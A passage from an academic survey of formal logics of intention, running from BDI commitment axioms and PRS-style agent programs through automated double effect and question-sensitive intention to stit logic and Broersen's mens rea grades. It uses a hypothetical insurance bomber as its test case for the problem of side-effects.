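Fasli traces realism to Cohen and Levesque and objects to it with her own example. An agent intends to bomb a weapons factory and believes that this will kill the children in a nearby school. Under realism, the agent also intends to kill the children.

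Strong realism avoids this, but the three principles it violates all allow an agent to have one attitude without another. Rao and Georgeff (1991) acknowledged in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* that their logic solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of the asymmetry thesis.

Under strong realism, whether the long-shot bomber can intend an explosion depends on why he doubts that the bomb will work. Suppose he thinks the detonator is probably a dud. Then some of his belief worlds contain a dud, and no branch in those worlds leads to an explosion. He does not believe that an explosion is an option, so he cannot intend one. Now suppose he thinks the detonator is sound but rarely fires. Each belief world then has a branch where it fires and one where it does not, so an explosion is always an option and he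 can intend it. His chance of success is 1% in both cases, and it is hard to see why the source of his doubt should determine what he intends.

Weak realism permits the intention in both cases, because it requires only that he not believe an explosion is impossible, and he doesn't believe that in either case. Fasli calls agents that can form such intentions "bold". She suggests that share-trading software may need to be bold, while air traffic control software should be cautious. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, also deny that there is one correct set of axioms. They count twelve possible systems and say designers should choose one to suit the application.

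### When an agent gives up an intention

Cohen and Levesque made persistence part of the definition of intention. Rao and Georgeff instead describe persistence with separate axioms about how intentions change, so that different agents can be committed in different ways. They give three examples, in which q U r means that q stays true until r becomes true, or forever if r never does.

Blind commitment:
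INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U BEL(p))

Single-minded commitment:
INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p)))

Open-minded commitment:
INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇p)))

A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes success is an option, and an open-minded agent may do so when success is no longer one of its goals.

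If the police find the bomb on Thursday, a single-minded bomber can give up, but a blindly committed one cannot. If the insurer pays him by mistake, a single-minded bomber has to carry on, because he can still blow up the aircraft. An open-minded bomber can give up once he no longer has the goal of destroying it. Cohen and Levesque's basic definition of intention does not allow this, but their relative intentions do, if he intended the explosion only as long as he needed it to get the money. Rao and Georgeff regard an agent with relative intentions as an open-minded agent whose beliefs are always true.

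An agent can also combine strategies. Rao and Georgeff suggest an agent that is open-minded about its ends, so it can change its aims, but single-minded about its means, so it does not keep reconsidering how to achieve them.

Blind commitment has the same problem that Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's theory, because it also requires agents to give up every intention eventually. A blindly committed bomber will inevitably come to believe that the aircraft has exploded, even if the bomb is in a police station. If his beliefs are always true, the aircraft must explode.

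Rao and Georgeff recognize that their proof that committed agents succeed doesn't use the axiom linking intention to action, so it applies even to agents that never act on their intentions. They therefore add a theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its relevant beliefs as it acts. Such an agent will come to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are true, it will have. They think this also solves the Little Nell problem, since the agent can see that it might fail if it stopped acting on its intentions.

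### Intentions in running programs

Rao and Georgeff also had a practical reason for representing intentions separately. A stored intention lets a program keep to its current plan in a changing environment and reconsider only when something important happens. This is a compromise between two approaches. The program could recalculate the best action after every change, following decision theory, but the world may change further while it is calculating. Or it could carry out its original plan to the end, as ordinary programs do, but it may then fail because circumstances have changed.

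Rao and Georgeff's main example is OASIS, an air traffic management system that was on trial at Sydney airport in 1995. One component works out the best landing order and commits to it single-mindedly. If the wind changes, it keeps that order unless it no longer believes that the next aircraft can land at its assigned time.

OASIS belongs to the same line of work as the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), one of the first agent programs built on the BDI design, and its successor dMARS. These programs have a library of plans that programmers wrote in advance. Each plan has three parts: a trigger, a condition that must hold before the program can use the plan, and a body that lists actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of plans that the program has adopted, with the plan for a subgoal on top of the plan that needs it. Rao's 1996 programming language, AgentSpeak, represents intentions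 the same way.

Imagine a program of this kind in place of the bomber. It has the goal of getting money and has already adopted a plan to wreck the insured aircraft and then file a claim. Wrecking the aircraft has just entered its queue of events as a subgoal. The next cycle goes like this:

1. The program searches its library for plans that can wreck an aircraft in the present situation. It finds one for setting fire to the hangar at night and one for bombing a flight.
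2. It chooses the bombing plan.
3. It places the bombing plan on the stack, above the insurance plan.
4. It performs the first action in the bombing plan, which is to carry a bag on board.
5. It collects news from outside, including an announcement that the flight is full.
6. It drops any goals it has achieved and any intentions it can no longer carry out. The aircraft is still intact, so both plans remain.

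After this cycle, the stack contains the rest of the bombing plan and the step of filing the claim, but nothing about the passengers. The program has no plan for responding to a full flight, so the announcement changes only its beliefs. If the bomb kills everyone on board, the program will never have recorded an intention to kill them.

It may not have foreseen the deaths either. For speed, PRS stores only simple facts about the present as beliefs, not conditional statements. It can believe that there are passengers on board, but not that they will die if the aircraft explodes. Information about what leads to what is in the plans, and only if a programmer included it.

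This would be a reasonable record of direct intent if programmers wrote down every means as a subgoal, but they don't have to. Suppose the programmer had written one plan with three steps: carry the bag on board, set the timer, file the claim. The program would behave the same way, but its stack would not record that it was trying to wreck the aircraft. So the stack can omit means as well as side-effects.

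### Automating the doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is a traditional principle about when an action with both good and bad effects is permissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turned it into conditions that a computer can check. Their logic has a primitive operator I(a, t, φ), which means that agent a intends φ at time t. They reject possible worlds and give the operator its meaning through rules of proof.

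Their informal version has five conditions. The action must not be forbidden in itself. It must do more good than harm by at least a set amount. The agent must intend the good effects and none of the bad ones. The bad effects must not be a means to the good ones. The action must be unavoidable, meaning that the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for it.

The system receives a set of statements about the situation, including what the agent intends, and a number for how good or bad each effect is. An automated theorem prover then checks the first four conditions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left the fifth for future work because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. They report that the system simulated scenarios that psychologists had used to test whether people follow the doctrine.

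To test whether one effect is a means to another, the system deletes every statement that mentions the things involved in the first effect. If the second effect then no longer happens, the first was a means to it. For example, if someone breaks a window by throwing a stone and we delete the stone, the window does not break, so throwing the stone was a means to breaking it. They concede that the test is less intuitive when both effects involve the same object.

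In the insurance bombing, whether the deaths count as a means to the money depends on how the bad effect is worded. If it is "the passengers are dead", the system deletes only the passengers. The insurer still pays for the aircraft, so the deaths are not a means. If it is "the passengers are dead in the aircraft", the system deletes the aircraft too, which leaves nothing to insure, so the deaths count as a means.

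With the first wording and the bomber's own payoffs, the certain version passes most of the test. The net value of planting the bomb is 94.5, and the statements include his intention to get the money but no intention to kill. As it stands, only a rule against bombing aircraft would stop him, though a designer could also prevent this result by giving the passengers' lives a reasonable value, so that the harm outweighed the good. The missing fifth condition would help as well, since he could have stayed at home. The condition about intention does not stop him, because the system checks only that it cannot prove he intends to kill, without looking for evidence that he lacks that intention.

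With a primitive intention operator, the system can represent harm as a means without representing it as intended, which a definition of direct intent would not allow. The philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect depends on this distinction, because it permits some actions that use harm as a means as long as the agent does not intend the harm.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that their system could also check other AI systems, including neural networks, if a few of those systems' parameters are available. But their system needs the agent's intentions as one of its inputs.

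### Where the intentions come from

A system that has learned its behaviour from data may have no plan library and no stack of intentions. Suppose a trained neural network controls a robot that carries the bag onto the aircraft. To determine whether it intends the deaths using Rao and Georgeff's logic, we would need to know its intention worlds. Its behaviour does not reveal them, because the model with w₂ and the model without it predict the same actions. Ward and colleagues, citing a 2017 paper by Andreas Herzig and others, make the related objection that BDI frameworks are hard to combine with statistical learning.

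One reply is that the logic was never meant for discovering an agent's intentions. In *Formal Methods in DAI*, a chapter on logic for distributed artificial intelligence, Singh, Rao and Georgeff say that a designer can use such a logic to specify an agent and verify how it will behave, whether or not the agent itself can reason. Designers do not have to discover an agent's intentions if they have written them in. This is a fair defence of the logic, but it means that we cannot use the logic to determine what a learned system intends.

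The programs do not follow the logic exactly. In the logic, a bomber who intends to blow up a full aircraft also intends it to be full, but a program records only the goals it has explicitly adopted. Rao and Georgeff admit that an interpreter faithful to the logic would be impractical, because it would need proofs that no procedure can compute. So even a designer who proves something about an agent's intentions in the logic still has to show that it is true of the program.

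In 2009, Yoav Shoham proposed starting from something closer to a program. As van Zee and colleagues describe his view, an agent has a planner that decides what to do and a database that keeps its beliefs and intentions consistent when the agent learns a new fact or adopts a new intention. Van Zee and colleagues built their theory of commitment toward time on this proposal.

Rao and Georgeff distinguish strong beliefs, which do not depend on the agent's plans, from weak beliefs, which do. An agent that intends an action weakly believes that the action will have its usual results. It need not believe that the conditions for the action will be met, but it must not believe that they won't be. A household robot can plan to cook for guests before it knows they are coming, and should drop the plan if it learns they are not.

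On this view, the bomber's intention is to plant the bomb on Friday. He does not intend the deaths, because they are a result of the action and he only weakly believes they will happen. But the explosion and the payout are also results of the action, so he doesn't intend them either. The database separates what he plans to do from what he expects to happen, but it cannot mark which expected results are the purpose of the plan. It also cannot represent the long-shot version, because van Zee and colleagues do not consider actions with uncertain effects.

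An agent's recorded intentions may even imply that it will do something that is not among them. Van Zee and colleagues imagine that their robot Bobby intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment later, but can't afford both. Its plans are still coherent if it could rob a bank in between. If robbing the bank is the only way to carry out both, the database implies that Bobby will do it, even if it would much rather not.

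## Intention relative to a decision problem

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the bomber avoids intending the deaths only if his intention worlds include one he thinks impossible, where the aircraft explodes and everyone survives. A more recent approach drops this requirement and holds that an agent intends only outcomes that bear on the decision it is making. Beddor and Goldstein developed this idea in *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* (2023), and Khaitovich and Özgün revised it because they thought it still counted some side-effects as intended.

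### Four kinds of closure

Khaitovich and Özgün list four closure principles that a logic of intention should avoid. Here ⊞p means that p is true in every world in the model. They read it either as "p is knowable a priori" or as "the agent knows p".

- Logical entailment: if p → q is a truth of logic, so is INTEND(p) → INTEND(q).
- Necessary entailment: ⊞(p → q) → (INTEND(p) → INTEND(q)).
- Logical equivalence: if p ↔ q is a truth of logic, so is INTEND(p) ↔ INTEND(q).
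- Necessary equivalence: ⊞(p ↔ q) → (INTEND(p) ↔ INTEND(q)).

They count a logic as having the side-effect problem if it validates even one of these. Most earlier work focused on entailment. The dentist's patient is a counterexample to closure under necessary entailment, because the filling entails pain, although pain can occur without a filling. The equivalence principles are weaker, since they apply only when two outcomes occur in exactly the same worlds.

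One reason closure fails is that people have limited knowledge. Someone can intend to keep to a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine, because she doesn't know what cysteine is or that it comes from animals. The other reason is that people can intend only what they believe they control. In an example from Beddor and Goldstein, the police intend to arrest whoever committed a murder, but they do not intend that there was a murder.

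Khaitovich and Özgün argue that lack of control also defeats closure under equivalence. A doctor tells a patient that he will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and that treatment will cut the chance to 50%. The patient accepts, intending to have a 50% chance of keeping his teeth. He knows this is also a 50% chance of losing them, but he does not intend that. In their other example, a monarch always spends tax revenue on official ceremonies. A citizen intends to pay her taxes to stay out of trouble. She knows she pays in exactly the worlds where the monarch spends her taxes on ceremonies, yet she need not intend the ceremonies.

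In one sense the citizen controls the spending, since she could prevent it by not paying. Khaitovich and Özgün point to a stricter account, on which people control an outcome only if their own actions are central to explaining it. By that standard she lacks control, because the explanation of the ceremonies is mainly about the monarch. The bomber has control in both senses, since he could prevent the deaths by staying at home and his bomb is the main explanation of them. If he doesn't intend the deaths, the reason must be something other than lack of control. Beddor and Goldstein similarly treat hangovers as under a drinker's control but not part of what she is deciding.

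### Intentions as answers to "what to do?"

Beddor and Goldstein start from the idea that people form an intention by settling the question of what to do. They model this question as a partition, which divides a region of possible worlds into non-overlapping cells, one for each course of action the agent is considering. They call the partition the agent's decision problem. If Barry is deciding what to cook, one cell contains the worlds where he cooks hamburgers, another the worlds where he cooks risotto, and so on.

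An outcome bears on the decision problem if one can describe it by listing whole cells. "Barry cooks hamburgers or risotto" does, because it covers two cells and nothing else. Let D be the decision problem, R the region it divides, and [p] the set of worlds where p is true. Let Con be the set of worlds where everything the agent intends comes about. Then:

p bears on D if and only if [p] ∩ R is a union of cells of D

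INTEND(p) if and only if Con ⊆ [p] and p bears on D

The requirement that p be true throughout Con is the usual possible-worlds definition. The requirement that p bear on D is the new part.

Beddor and Goldstein add two constraints so that agents still intend the means to their ends. The first is that Con may contain only worlds the agent believes possible. The second is that if an outcome bears on the decision problem, any action the agent believes necessary to achieve it must also bear on the problem. In their example, Carol intends to get drunk and believes that she must buy alcohol to do so. She must therefore intend to buy it, but she need not intend the hangover she expects. They explain the difference by pointing out that deliberation takes effort. Thinking about whether to buy alcohol makes Carol more likely to succeed in drinking it, but thinking about whether to have a hangover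 does not.

The certain version of the bombing shows how this works with four worlds. Each world here is a single course of events.

| World | What the bomber does | Explosion and payout | The passengers | Does he believe it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Plants the bomb | Yes | Die | Yes |
| w₂ | Plants the bomb | Yes | Survive | No |
| w₃ | Stays at home | No | Survive | Yes |
| w₄ | Stays at home | No | Die of food poisoning | No |

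He is deciding whether to plant the bomb, so the cells are {w₁, w₂} and {w₃, w₄}. Con is {w₁}. The explosion and the payout happen in w₁ and w₂, which make up a whole cell, so he intends both. The deaths happen in w₁ and w₄, one world from each cell, so they do not bear on his decision and he does not intend them.

### When the money and the deaths go together

This verdict depends on w₂ and w₄, which the bomber believes impossible. Beddor and Goldstein do not settle which worlds the decision problem should divide. They suggest the worlds the agent believes possible, the worlds that fit some of its beliefs, or the worlds that resemble its actual circumstances.

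If we use the worlds the bomber believes possible, only w₁ and w₃ remain, and each is a cell by itself. The explosion, the payout and the deaths all happen only in w₁. The definition can't distinguish them, so under this definition he intends all three.

Adding either w₂ or w₄ to the region reverses the verdict. This is odd if the region contains only worlds he believes possible. Suppose he comes to think that the passengers might die of food poisoning if he stayed at home. The region then includes w₄, so he no longer intends that they die, even though his reasons for planting the bomb haven't changed. He still intends that they die in the explosion, because that happens only in w₁, which is still a whole cell.

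Beddor and Goldstein have good reason to prefer a wider region. They criticise the linguist Irene Heim's account of intention with the example of a bomber who attacks a munitions factory and believes that nearby civilians will die if and only if someone bombs it. On Heim's account, he intends the civilians' deaths if he intends the bombing. Beddor and Goldstein's own theory has the same consequence if the region contains only what he believes possible. Carol's decision problem also has a cell that she thinks is impossible, in which she drinks without buying alcohol.

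But widening the region does not help when no world contains one outcome without the other. If a modeller treats the link between explosions and deaths as a law, there is no w₂ or w₄ to add.

Beddor and Goldstein also offer a more refined definition, though for a different reason. Suppose a skier's decision problem has two cells, one where she skis at both Zermatt and Chamonix and one where she does not. On the original definition, she can intend to ski at both resorts without intending to ski at Chamonix. To prevent this, they require that the *subject matter* of a sentence be part of the decision problem. The subject matter of a simple sentence is the question of whether it is true, and a sentence with "and" or "or" combines the subject matters of its parts. A decision problem that covers skiing at both resorts must then also cover skiing at each. However, they model these questions as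 partitions too, so two simple sentences that are true in the same worlds have the same subject matter.

Khaitovich and Özgün add a case in which partitions give the wrong result even without a harmful side-effect. A station has two platforms, and a train leaves each of them every hour. The ticket clerk has 48 tickets marked with service numbers, and a customer asks for number (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but is only trying to hand over the right ticket. If each ticket has its own cell, the tickets for platform 2 form a union of cells, as do the tickets for 13:00. This partition therefore implies that the clerk intends the customer to leave from that platform at that time. This seems wrong to Khaitovich and Özgün because the clerk is not concerned with the platform or the time.

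### Decision problems as topics

Their solution is to stop defining decision problems as sets of worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün treat problems as basic objects, and use a function s to assign each simple sentence the set of problems it would at least partly solve. Problems can combine: a ⊕ b is the problem of dealing with both a and b, and anything that partly solves a also partly solves a ⊕ b. A sentence and its negation bear on the same problems, because deciding whether to do something is also deciding whether not to do it. A sentence with "and" or "or" bears on a problem only if both its parts do. If f is the problem the agent faces, then:

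INTEND(p) if and only if Con ⊆ [p] and f ∈ s(p)

We can now separate the deaths from the money even if w₁ and w₃ are the only worlds. Let a be the problem of how to get the money and b the problem of what should happen to the passengers. The explosion and the payout bear on a, and the deaths bear on b. Con is {w₁} throughout.

| Problem the bomber faces | Does he intend the explosion and the payout? | Does he intend the deaths? |
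|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No |
| b | No | Yes |
| a ⊕ b | Yes | Yes |

A logic is hyperintensional if it can distinguish sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds. This logic can distinguish even logically equivalent sentences. A bomber who faces decision problem a intends that the aircraft explode. He does not intend that the aircraft explode and the passengers either die or not die, because that sentence mentions the passengers. For the same reason, he does not intend every logical truth, whereas in Rao and Georgeff's logic he would.

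Khaitovich and Özgün give a full set of axioms. The main ones for intention are:

INTEND(p) → ¬INTEND(¬p)

(INTEND(p) ∧ INTEND(q)) ↔ INTEND(p ∧ q)

⊞(q → p) → ((INTEND(q) ∧ INTEND(p*)) → INTEND(p))

Here p* is the conjunction of "r or not r" for each simple sentence r in p. Since p* is true in every world, the agent intends it exactly when p bears on the agent's problem. The last axiom is therefore a restricted form of closure, under which an agent intends a necessary consequence of its intentions if that consequence bears on its problem.

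They prove that these axioms are sound and strongly complete, meaning that a conclusion is derivable from some premises exactly when it is true wherever the premises are true, in every model of this kind. The theorem does not establish that the models describe intention correctly, or that a particular bomber faces a rather than a ⊕ b.

The proof also indicates that the axioms require little of a decision problem. Khaitovich and Özgün construct models in which a problem is just a set of simple sentences, and a longer sentence bears on it if all its simple parts are in the set. The axioms therefore allow a decision problem to be a list of topics, in which case the bomber does not intend the deaths if "the passengers die" is not on the list.

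### Where the aims come from

The other input is Con, the worlds where the agent's intentions come about. Beddor and Goldstein describe several ways to obtain it without choosing between them. One is to take the worlds the agent likes best among those it believes possible. In the long-shot version, the bomber likes best the world where the bomb works, so he can intend the explosion although he expects it not to happen. This improves on Cohen and Levesque's definition.

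This method goes wrong because it ranks outcomes and ignores how likely they are. Suppose the bomb works only 0.1% of the time. Planting it is then worth about -0.4, so the bomber stays at home. But he still most prefers the world where the bomb works, so unless he has already ruled out planting it, the method counts him as intending to blow up the aircraft.

Another option is to identify Con with everything the agent believes possible. Intending an outcome then means believing it will happen and having it bear on one's decision. Under this definition, the long-shot bomber does not intend the aircraft to explode, because he does not believe it will. Beddor and Goldstein also allow for Bratman's view that intention is a distinct attitude, in which case a modeller has to specify Con separately.

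### Whether intentions add up

Both theories keep agglomeration, the principle that an agent who intends p and intends q also intends both p and q. Beddor and Goldstein note that it sounds strange to say that Ana intends to ski at Zermatt this winter and intends to ski at Chamonix this winter, but does not intend to ski at both. They give each agent a single decision problem covering all its current options, partly because one plan can restrict another. For example, what Barry cooks for dinner may limit what he can have for lunch tomorrow.

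One of the two, Goldstein, had earlier argued against the principle of agglomeration in *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (2016). In the paper's example, Susan wants to visit 20 cathedrals but can afford tickets for only 19. She is sure that a closure or a strike will stop her from visiting one of them, so she plans all 20 visits in detail. She intends each visit, and she also intends to miss at least one cathedral. This seems reasonable, but agglomeration would require her to intend all 20 visits together, which contradicts her intention to miss one.

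The same problem affects a bomber with more than one target. Suppose he insures 20 aircraft and plants an unreliable bomb on each, certain that at least one bomb will fail. If he intended each explosion, all 20 would happen in every world in Con. But he believes that is impossible, and Con contains only worlds he believes possible. So there must be at least one aircraft he doesn't intend to destroy, although he has the same attitude to all of them.

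Goldstein proposes that intentions come in degrees that obey the laws of probability, and that an agent intends an outcome if the degree is high enough. The bomber could then intend each explosion to degree 0.95 and all 20 together to degree 0. Beddor and Goldstein acknowledge this objection and say one could combine degrees of intention with their requirement that the outcome bear on the decision. Khaitovich and Özgün mention another objection, by Steven Sverdlik, that agglomeration would push people towards one enormous compound intention. They keep the principle and leave closer analysis for later.

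### Who describes the problem

The main drawback of both theories is that they take the agent's decision problem as an input. The bomber's lawyer could say that the bomber was only deciding how to get the money, and a prosecutor could say that he was also deciding what should happen to the passengers. His beliefs, values and actions are the same under both descriptions, but he intends the deaths only under the prosecutor's.

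A conveniently chosen description of the decision problem can exclude means, as well as side-effects, from what an agent intends. Khaitovich and Özgün have no axiom requiring the means to bear on a problem whenever the end does. A modeller could therefore leave the explosion off the list of topics, and the bomber would count as intending to collect the insurance but not as intending the explosion.

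Beddor and Goldstein consider the complaint that their solution is stipulated. They reply that their constraints follow from what a decision problem is, since each option must be something the agent is actually deliberating about. So we can't omit an option just to get the verdict we want. But an agent may also deliberate about side-effects. They describe a more reflective Carol, who thinks about the hangover before deciding to drink anyway. If her decision problem includes everything she considers, she intends the hangover. Likewise, the bomber in our example takes the deaths into account, giving them a value of -5.

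Beddor and Goldstein therefore suggest building the decision problem only from acts that the agent believes would help cause what it wants, all things considered. Buying and drinking alcohol qualify, but having a hangover does not. For the bomber, planting the bomb and blowing up the aircraft qualify, but killing the passengers does not. They offer this as a "proof of concept" without committing to it, because philosophers disagree about how to separate intended effects from foreseen ones.

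When w₁ and w₃ are the only worlds, a partition can't separate the explosion from the deaths even with this test, because both occur in the same worlds. The test would work with Khaitovich and Özgün's topics, which can include the explosion and leave out the deaths. But then the causal test would distinguish means from side-effects, and the decision problem would only record the result.

There is also a case for including the deaths. Peet quotes Bratman's view that someone who seriously considers an effect while deliberating should, if honest with himself, see that he is deciding on the action and the effect together. Bratman denies that people intend everything they decide on, so he need not conclude that this person intends the effect. On Peet's contrastive account, the bomber intends to kill the passengers rather than stay at home, but does not intend to kill them rather than let them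 live. Anyone who attributes an intention must then specify the alternative, which makes it harder to reach a convenient verdict by leaving something out.

Khaitovich and Özgün leave belief and a formal account of control to future work, so their logic provides no independent way to check which decision problem an agent faces. Definitions that use causal models have a related weakness, because their results can depend on which variables the modeller includes. For a trained network, it may be unclear whether any list of options is under consideration, in which case the modeller would have to supply the decision problem.

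## Stit logic: knowingly seeing to an outcome

Most of the theories so far need someone to specify what the agent is after, whether as chosen worlds, intention worlds or a decision problem. Stit logic, short for "sees to it that", allows a definition of intent without this. The definition uses only what an agent's choice guarantees and what the agent knows about that, so intending an outcome would mean knowingly bringing it about. The approach grew out of a series of articles by Belnap, Perloff and Xu.

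### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic, like Rao and Georgeff's logic, models time as a tree that branches towards the future. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is one complete path through it, so several histories can pass through the same moment.

An agent's choice at a moment is a set of histories. When the bomber plants his bomb, he rules out every history in which he stays at home, but he may leave several others open. In the long-shot version, three histories run through the moment at which he decides:

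| History | What the bomber does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Plants the bomb | The bomb works, the insurer pays and the passengers die |
| h₂ | Plants the bomb | The bomb fails, the insurer pays nothing and the passengers live |
| h₃ | Stays at home | The insurer pays nothing and the passengers live |

He has two choices, {h₁, h₂} and {h₃}. An agent's choices at a moment never overlap, and together they cover all the histories through that moment. The logic does not name actions or describe how they work. In *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, Khaitovich (2022) explains agency in this framework as the ability to restrict the possible histories to a particular subset.

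An agent sees to it that p if p comes true on every history its choice leaves open:

STIT(p) is true on history h if and only if p comes true on every history in the choice that contains h.

If the bomb works, h₁ is the actual history and the bomber has killed the passengers. But he has not *seen to it* that they die, because his choice also allows h₂, in which they survive. Seeing to an outcome requires guaranteeing it whatever else happens, not just causing it.

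Stit logicians add two rules about choices. First, an agent cannot choose between histories that only branch later, so on Monday the bomber cannot choose the history in which the bomb works on Friday over the one in which it fails. Second, choices that different agents make at the same moment are independent, meaning that every combination of them is possible.

In older versions of stit logic, a choice and its result are simultaneous. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, puts the result at the next moment, because acting takes time and most formal models of computation also place results there. In the bomber example, we can treat everything from planting the bomb to collecting the money as a single step.

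### Results that could have failed

On the definition above, an agent sees to everything that was going to happen anyway. If the sun rises on every history, it rises on every history in the bomber's choice, so he sees to it that the sun rises. Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention had the same trouble with the sunrise. The stit logician's remedy is a "deliberative" operator, which requires that the result could have failed:

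DSTIT(p) = STIT(p) ∧ ¬SETTLED(p)

SETTLED(p) means that p comes true on every history through the present moment. In the certain version, the bomber deliberatively sees to it that the passengers die, because they would have lived if he had stayed at home, but he doesn't deliberatively see to it that the sun rises, because that is already settled.

Broersen uses this operator to capture part of what the law means by a voluntary act. For example, someone throws a man off a building, and he survives by landing on a passer-by, who dies. The falling man may know what is about to happen, but no choice of his could prevent it, so he has committed no criminal act.

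Having an alternative is not enough to make an act voluntary. In another of Broersen's examples, you have a deadly contagious disease without knowing it, sit down next to someone on a train, and infect him. You could have sat elsewhere, but you did not infect him voluntarily, because you did not know you were infecting him.

### Adding knowledge

Broersen represents each agent's knowledge by specifying which situations the agent cannot tell apart. A situation is a moment together with a history, so an agent can know or fail to know what it is doing, as well as what the world is like. KNOW(p) is true if p is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. An agent knowingly sees to it that p when KNOW(STIT(p)) is true, meaning that its choice guarantees p in all of those situations.

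Take a bomb that always works, and suppose the bomber has not heard whether the airline is flying the aircraft full or empty. The model now needs two moments:

| Moment | History | What the bomber does | Does the insurer pay? | Do passengers die? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁, full flight | h₁ | Plants the bomb | Yes | Yes |
| m₁, full flight | h₂ | Stays at home | No | No |
| m₂, empty flight | h₃ | Plants the bomb | Yes | No |
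| m₂, empty flight | h₄ | Stays at home | No | No |

He knows whether he is planting the bomb but not which moment he is at, so he cannot tell h₁ from h₃, or h₂ from h₄. Suppose the flight is full and he plants the bomb. His choice guarantees the payout on both h₁ and h₃, so he knowingly sees to it that the insurer pays. It guarantees deaths on h₁ but not on h₃, so he sees to the deaths, but not knowingly. If he then reads that the flight is full, he can rule out h₃, and he knowingly sees to both the payout and the deaths.

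Knowingly doing something depends on what an agent knows just after choosing, before it learns what others chose at the same time. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, distinguish this knowledge from what the agent knows regardless of its choice and from what it knows after all the choices are revealed. If the long-shot bomber sees the wreck on the news, he then knows that his bomb destroyed the aircraft, but he did not know this when he planted the bomb.

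Logicians disagree about how to define knowing action. According to Khaitovich, John Horty and Eric Pacuit argue that the agent must know that a *type* of action is effective, and they introduce a new operator for performing such an action. Broersen adds only an ordinary knowledge operator. In *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019), Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that Horty's models tie knowledge to moments alone, so agents in them can't know which action they are performing.

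Broersen also assumes that an agent can know about the next moment only what its own choice guarantees. In his logic, knowing that something will happen and knowingly seeing to it are therefore equivalent. If the bomber knows that the sun will rise, he knowingly sees to it that it does. Broersen proposes two deliberative versions of knowing action that avoid this, and the stronger one requires the agent to know that the result is not settled:

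KNOW(STIT(p)) ∧ KNOW(¬SETTLED(p))

The weaker one requires only that the agent not know that the result *is* settled.

### Broersen's grades of guilty mind

Broersen developed this logic to analyse mens rea, the "guilty mind" that most crimes require besides a forbidden act. He lists five grades from American law, from most to least culpable: acting purposefully, knowingly, recklessly and negligently, and strict liability, where the state of mind is irrelevant.

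He represents each grade as a rule that an agent can break. Let V mean that a violation has occurred, and let p be the lawful result, here that nobody is killed. Three of his rules depend on what the agent knows:

Forbidding knowing harm: SETTLED(KNOW(STIT(¬p)) → STIT(V))

Forbidding knowing omission: SETTLED(KNOW(¬STIT(p)) → STIT(V))

Forbidding recklessness: SETTLED(¬KNOW(STIT(p)) → STIT(V))

Someone breaks the rule against knowing harm if he knowingly guarantees that people die. He breaks the rule against knowing omission if he knows that his choice does not guarantee their safety. The rule against recklessness is the most demanding, because he breaks it unless he *knowingly* guarantees their safety. Broersen came across the rule against knowing omission while writing out the formulas, not in the law, and he takes it as evidence that the legal categories could be finer.

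We can apply the rules to three bombers, assuming that staying at home would have guaranteed everyone's safety:

| | Bomb always works, flight known to be full | Bomb works 1% of the time, flight known to be full | Bomb always works, flight may be full or empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does he break the rule against knowing harm? | Yes | No | No |
| Does he break the rule against knowing omission? | Yes | Yes | No |
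| Does he break the rule against recklessness? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The long-shot bomber knows that his action does not guarantee the passengers' survival. The bomber in the last column does not know this, because the flight may be empty, in which case the bomb can't harm any passengers. If he thinks the flight is 99% likely to be full, he is almost certain to kill people, yet he breaks only one rule, while the long-shot bomber, who will almost certainly kill nobody, breaks two. The logic distinguishes only between what an agent knows and what it does not, so it can't represent how likely the deaths are.

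Broersen's formulas do not distinguish negligence from strict liability, since neither depends on what the agent actually knew. He leaves out the purposeful grade because his logic contains no goals or intentions.

### Whether knowing action is intention

Knowing action is one grade below purpose in Broersen's scheme, and he does not offer it as a definition of intent. He addressed the higher grade in *Making a start with the stit logic analysis of intentional action* (2011), again motivated by the law's degrees of intent. There he distinguishes the choices an agent makes from those it knows or believes it is making and those it makes intentionally. He then analyses the side-effect problem in terms of how knowing and intentional action interact.

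Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin and Eunate Mayor (2014) also combined stit with knowledge. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe this work as an attempt to formalise how people attribute responsibility, along with related emotions such as guilt. Analysing responsibility in terms of knowledge does not imply that knowledge is intent, because people can be responsible for things they did not intend.

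The equation is still worth testing, because it is the simplest definition available to anyone who has a logic of action and knowledge but no operator for intention. It would turn the legal category of knowledge into the whole of intent. Using Broersen's stronger deliberative version to exclude the sunrise, it says:

INTEND(p) if and only if KNOW(STIT(p)) ∧ KNOW(¬SETTLED(p))

In the certain version, the bomber knows that the flight is full, that planting the bomb guarantees the explosion, the payout and the deaths, and that none of these was already settled. Under the definition, he therefore intends all three. He would also intend all three if he had bombed the aircraft because he hated the passengers and regarded the money as a bonus. The definition doesn't include what he wants, so it can't distinguish an end from a side-effect. For the same reason, it implies that a dentist's patient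 who is certain of the pain intends it.

This follows from the meaning of the operators. Suppose an agent knowingly sees to p and knows that q comes true on every history where p does. Then, in every situation the agent considers possible, q comes true on every history its choice allows. The agent therefore knowingly sees to q as well, unless it does not know that q is avoidable.

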